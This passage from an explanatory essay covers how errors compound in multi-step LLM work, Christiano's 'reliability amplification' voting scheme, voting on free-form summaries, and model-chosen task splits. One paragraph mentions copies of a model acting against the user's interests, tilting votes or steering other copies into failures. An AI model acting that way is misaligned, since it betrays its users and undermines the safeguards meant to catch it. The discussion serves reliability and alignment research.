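Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including list reversal, multiplication and a version of the Tower of Hanoi. It fit Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 well in most cases. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula did fit when the prompt required one digit-by-digit method.

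The formula describes single responses, so it is consistent with the million-step result and helps explain it. A call that makes one move is short enough to stay on the flat part of the curve, however long the whole puzzle is. The steep drop also supports Xu and colleagues' assumption that the loss from a single pass can grow faster than linearly.

### Reliability amplification

Alignment researchers had considered voting as a remedy for compounding errors much earlier. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the paper on iterated amplification, pointed out that combining many copies of a model makes the result more capable but less reliable. If a decision depends on ten copies and each fails 1% of the time, the decision fails about 10% of the time. Christiano called the voting remedy "reliability amplification".

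In the basic version, three copies discuss a question and each proposes an action. All three then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks a proposal with the most votes. If failures are independent and each copy fails 1% of the time, two or more fail about 0.03% of the time. When just one fails, the other two can outvote it if they recognize each other's proposals as good.

Christiano was mainly concerned with copies that act against the user's interests, not with arithmetic errors. A bad copy could still tilt the choice between two acceptable proposals toward the worse one. If it were much more capable than the others, it might also steer them into a failure they couldn't foresee.

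The scheme also has trouble when there are many good answers. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks among them at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognize each other's answers as good, voting can't bring the error rate below 1%. A series of decisions is harder still, because three copies may each have a sound plan but take different first steps. After the vote, all of them must be able to continue the winning plan.

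### What free-form summaries lack

A chapter can have many good summaries, and two of them almost never use the same words, so a program can't take a vote by counting matching answers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) places the million-step system within a theory of networks that correct their own errors. It excludes free-form debate between models from that theory because the messages are "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong".

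A program could instead break each summary into separate facts and vote on those. In the nine-chunk mystery, this would remove a random mistake, such as a claim in one summary out of five that the cook borrowed the key. But it would also remove the clue if only one summary in five mentioned the key. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns against this in its instructions for combining several agents' reports, which state that one good account of an important point outweighs many reports that omit it. Keeping anything that appears in even one summary would preserve the clue but also the mistake about the cook, and the program would have to check the source to tell which is true.

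Errors in summaries are probably not independent either. Every copy that summarizes the *Pride and Prejudice* passage gets the same ambiguous "hand" and lacks the same chapter, so most copies could well make the same mistake. Most could also leave out a detail that seems unimportant in its own chunk, and adding votes would then make the omission more likely to win.

Summarization usually meets the remaining condition, a known way to split the task, because a program can cut a book by length. But a known split isn't always a good one. In the search for the second-smallest number in a list, every vote could be correct for its chunk and the final answer would still be wrong.

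### Voting on the split itself

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the model decides how to split a problem. Several model calls each propose a way to divide it into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the results, and other calls vote for the best proposal. The system repeats this on each subproblem until the subproblems are simple enough or the tree reaches a set depth. It then uses the same kind of vote to choose each solution and each combined answer. The voting calls judge which candidate is best, so the answers don't have to match exactly.

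They tested it on multiplication with GPT-4.1 mini and a depth limit of 5. As the number of votes needed to win increased, accuracy reached 100% for pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% for pairs of six-digit numbers, well above what the model achieved alone. In this test, errors did not build up to a failure in a recursive tree where the model chose the splits, though multiplication has a single correct answer and a well-known way to break it into parts.

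The 2026 work has not taken this much further. Pushkin and Abbé still supply the strategy, and no experiment appears to have tested voting on model-chosen splits at anything near a million steps. Cognizant describes the original system as a way to carry out a known plan and lists planning as the next goal. Voting on plans is harder to get right than voting on moves, because a flaw in a split may not show until the system combines the answers.
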